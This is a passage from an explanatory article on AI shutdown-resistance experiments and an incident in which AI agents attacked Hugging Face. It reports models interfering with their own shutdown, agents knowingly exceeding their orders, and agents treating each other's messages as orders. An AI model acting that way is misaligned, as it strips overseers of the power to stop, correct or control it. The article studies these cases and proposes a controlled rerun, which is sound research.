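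In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reran the experiment. The original instructions were to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, with no indication of which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models stopped interfering. A model that put survival above its instructions should have kept resisting, so the result suggests that these models had interfered because they were unsure which order came first. It doesn't rule out a weak preference for survival that a clear order can override. Palisade later tested more models and wordings, and reported in September 2025 that some models, including Grok 4, still sometimes interfered despite explicit instructions not to.

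Unclear instructions are a less likely explanation for the Hugging Face attack, because the agents' orders ruled out other approaches and many agents wrote that they were exceeding those orders. But the agents may have treated each other's messages as further orders. Only a rerun could show how much this mattered, but OpenAI deactivated the main model after the incident and restricted access to it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to investigate whether agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

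If researchers had access to the model, they could run new copies in a simulation of the same setting and give half of them the scorer's code. If those copies ignored the simulated Hugging Face while the others attacked it, a proper comparison would then support METR's judgement. If both groups attacked equally often, the search for solutions or the influence of other agents would better explain the attacks. The two groups would need separate message boards, or the copies that already had the code might join the attack because the others asked them to.
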